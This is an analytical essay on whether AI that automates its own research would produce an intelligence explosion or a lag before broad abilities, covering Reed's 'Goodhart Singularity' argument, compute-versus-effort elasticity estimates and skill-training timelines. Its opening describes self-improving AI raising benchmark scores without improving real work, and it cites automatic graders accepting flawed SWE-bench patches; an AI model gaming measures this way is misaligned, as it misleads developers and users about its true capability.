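Reed expects that an AI improving itself inside a data centre would get better at benchmarks without getting much better at the work they are meant to measure. He calls this a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He warns that his claims are bombastic and marks some steps of the argument as weaker than others.

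| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| AI gets good only at what it can practise | Argued from AI's uneven abilities and from how companies train models |
| AI companies lack the data to let models practise most work | "Partly a guess", in Reed's words |
| Learning from fewer examples won't help, because most work leaves no usable examples | Argued from analogies and a thought experiment |
| AI can't grade its own practice at work it doesn't yet understand | Argued, with evidence from a programming benchmark |
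| Some data don't exist until customers and markets respond | Speculative, as Reed says himself |
| Wide ability therefore waits for wide deployment | Follows if the other steps hold |

Reed's evidence about practice comes partly from Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI. Mechanize says that one engineer spends about a week on each environment, and that each environment fixes one observed failure in a leading model. Reed concedes that such training may generalise better than this suggests, but he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated it by now. The transfer experiments are better evidence than the lack of a demonstration, but they only partly support him. Training in mathematics often helps with science and programming, but training in one simulated environment seldom helps much in another.

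Reed argues that the internet has many descriptions of work and much advice about it, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the product itself. He compares learning other jobs from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours making up for the missing data to teach AI programming. He thinks most jobs are in that position today.

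People need much less practice to learn a job. A new accountant who has textbook knowledge but doesn't know how the firm works becomes useful within months. An AI that learned as efficiently would need some practice in each job, but not billions of hours. Reed replies that researchers in an isolated data centre couldn't develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, because they could test it on games, software or scientific data that the model had never seen, though success there might not carry over to managing a sales team.

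Simulated practice needs a way to tell good work from bad, and automatic graders can be badly wrong. Reed cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where project maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader accepts. But a Goodhart singularity would require real quality to stay flat while scores rise, and this figure doesn't show that.

Reed links the point about markets to the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a new restaurant, because the customers don't know yet either. Reed says he may not fully understand this argument. Its main weakness is that human restaurateurs lack this information too, so AI could match the best of them without it, as long as it learned as well as they do from what happens after they open.

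Reed allows for some exceptions. AI companies are their own customers for programming and for some legal and marketing work, so they can collect data on that work themselves. A company could also build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors, although he expects that to be slow and expensive. He doesn't estimate how long the lag would last, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. The argument is essentially unchanged in the August 2026 podcast recording of Reed's essay.

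The essay seems to have drawn no full-length reply. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that models sometimes begin to generalise suddenly after long training, an effect known as grokking. If so, slow progress so far would be a poor guide to the future, though the reader accepts that nobody knows where the threshold is. The reader also expects companies to start with industries where deployment is easy and to get much of the data they need there.

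### What automated researchers could do

AI could take over the week of work that an engineer spends on each practice environment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Even a small part of that workforce could build environments for thousands of skills at once.

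Models can also produce their own practice data where a computer can check the result. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming already works this way, so models don't need a record of a person doing each task. The same paper accepts that this may not work as well in fields such as biology, where feedback can be slow, noisy or expensive. This concession is close to Reed's position, but it applies to some fields, not to most work.

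*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides AI's abilities into "narrow" ones, which help to improve algorithms, and "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities are needed to speed up AI research. Whether broad abilities also improve faster depends on how much each improvement in algorithms helps them, and on whether that help shrinks over time. For example, if algorithms improve twice as fast but each improvement does half as much for office skills, office skills improve no faster than before.

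Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. But an AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a method for learning on the job from very few examples. Broad abilities could then catch up quickly, because the AI could learn each new occupation much as a person does.

Whether automated researchers would find such a method is uncertain. If companies' current methods can't produce it, using them faster won't help. But fully automated research would include looking for new methods. If people would eventually have found the missing one, AI should find it too, and probably sooner. How much sooner depends partly on the computing power available for testing ideas.

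### Why computing power could cap the speed

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research effort, which people or AI can supply, and the computing power used in experiments. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing and laboratories respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, the elasticity is 0.5, because it is hard to replace one input with the other.

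A standard formula gives the pace of progress as

pace = (½ × effort^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where σ is the elasticity. It has the same form as Jones's formula for research tasks, in which a θ of −1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Effort, computing and pace all equal 1 today, and the two inputs count equally. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies research effort while computing power stays fixed.

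| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the effort | Pace with 1,000 times the effort | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, ρ is negative, so effort^ρ shrinks towards zero as effort grows. This leaves only the computing term, and the pace can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ). A laboratory with unlimited researchers would choose its experiments extremely well, but would still have to wait for the computers to run them.

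A cap doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. Suppose human researchers would need ten years to give AI all its missing abilities. Automated researchers would need five years at twice today's pace, two years at five times the pace, and less than four months at 32 times. They would take longer if ideas became harder to find along the way.

In this formula, doubling computing power doubles the highest possible pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. The added chips help less if experiments also have to grow with the leading models.

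### Whether the factory figure fits AI research

Epoch AI illustrates the limit with an elasticity of 0.7, which Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. It argues that at this value, any acceleration from software alone would end before AI became ten times as efficient. It also notes that, of the software fields it compared, AI has had the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress. This is consistent with progress depending on experiments, but the two could also have grown together for other reasons.

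Epoch AI admits that there was no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research and that its evidence was too weak to rule out a value of 1 or more. It still considers a software-only acceleration unlikely by default.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, gives several reasons why a figure from factories may not fit:

- Estimates from manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could multiply research effort thousands of times.
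- They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same computers.
- Over longer periods, producers reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful, and AI might do this in days or weeks.

Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for each experiment don't help if only experiments close to the size of the leading models are informative, because companies also use better algorithms to train larger models. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments that the world had enough compute to run fell. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which extra researchers couldn't have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7,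 since research staff grew quickly over the same years.

Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, which means the limit would hardly matter early on but could matter a lot later. This guess relies heavily on the judgement, formed partly in conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, so someone who finds a fivefold limit plausible has little reason to accept the guess.

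### Estimates for AI research itself

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those years, so the paper could measure how far the companies shifted towards it. Its two calculations gave opposite answers about whether computing can easily replace researchers.

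| What researchers combine their effort with | Estimated elasticity | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.58 | Effort can largely replace computing |
| Experiments close to the size of the leading models | −0.10 | Extra effort achieves almost nothing without more experiments |

An elasticity can't really be negative, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The calculations differ because leading models grew so much that an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper.

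Neither number is reliable. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make research computing nine times training computing rather than a third of it. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

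Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive and suggest that companies run an experiment that gives research teams random amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or with twice the computing.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines another limit, the computing needed to run the AI systems that do the research. If AI learns to do more research tasks but uses as much computing on each as before, the company has to spread the same machines over more work. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI also needs less computing per task. The paper's central estimate is that efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as research staff, barely above the ratio of 1 needed for progress to keep accelerating.

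Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the paper's simulations. The inputs cover a range of widely differing published estimates, so this figure is not the probability that progress would keep accelerating. The simulations also leave out limits on the computing power needed for experiments, and including them could only lower the figure.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a measure of returns to research effort. Fully automated research keeps speeding up if this measure is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, although the plausible range for two of them extends below 1. At the central values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, assuming that neither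 computing nor data limits it.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point made research 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at no more than about 9% per point, based on a fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's engineers and spread over 16 points. They expect the gain per point to rise. Anthropic staff later reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which suggests that it may have risen, though newer models also score higher on the ECI, so the larger speed-up is spread over more points.

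Extra AI researchers may also duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Millions of copies of one model may be especially prone to this if they tend to have the same ideas.

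### How the cause of the general factor changes the lag

The lag also depends on why AI's abilities rise together. In Burnham's "deep" world, where one ability drives the rest, automated researchers only have to improve that ability. In his "contingent" world, they have to add the missing skills separately, and the lag depends on who does that work and how quickly they get feedback.

Suppose that AI is still worse than people at 10,000 skills when it automates AI research, and that closing each gap takes a week of engineering. The table doesn't include the time and compute needed to train the models.

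| How AI gains the missing skills | Time to gain them all |
|---|---|
| One discovery improves every skill | However long the discovery takes |
| 100 people build the practice tasks, and computers check the results | About 2 years |
| 10,000 AI engineers build the tasks, and computers check the results | 1 week |
| 10,000 AI engineers build the tasks, and each skill needs a year of real use | About 1 year |
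| The same, but each skill needs four years of real use, one trial after another | About 4 years |

Training AI on each skill separately therefore doesn't have to be slow. If AI does the training, the total time depends mostly on how long the slowest skills take to practise. A company can test AI in thousands of workplaces at once and get a year of practice in each within a single year. But some feedback is slow however many AI engineers there are. It may take only months to learn whether customers like a restaurant, but it can take years to learn whether a bridge design or a cancer treatment works.

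AI companies also need employers to give them access to data on real work. Reed thinks organisations that hold this data have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies may respond by taking over whole lines of business themselves. Either could add years to closing the remaining gaps, however well AI learns.

AI companies' priorities could also lengthen the wait. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) suggests that companies might focus more on automating AI research, and less on wider economic uses, if they thought a software-driven explosion was likely. In a deep world they would lose little by doing this, because the improved AI would soon be good at the other work as well. If Reed is right, they would be delaying the deployment their models need to learn that other work.
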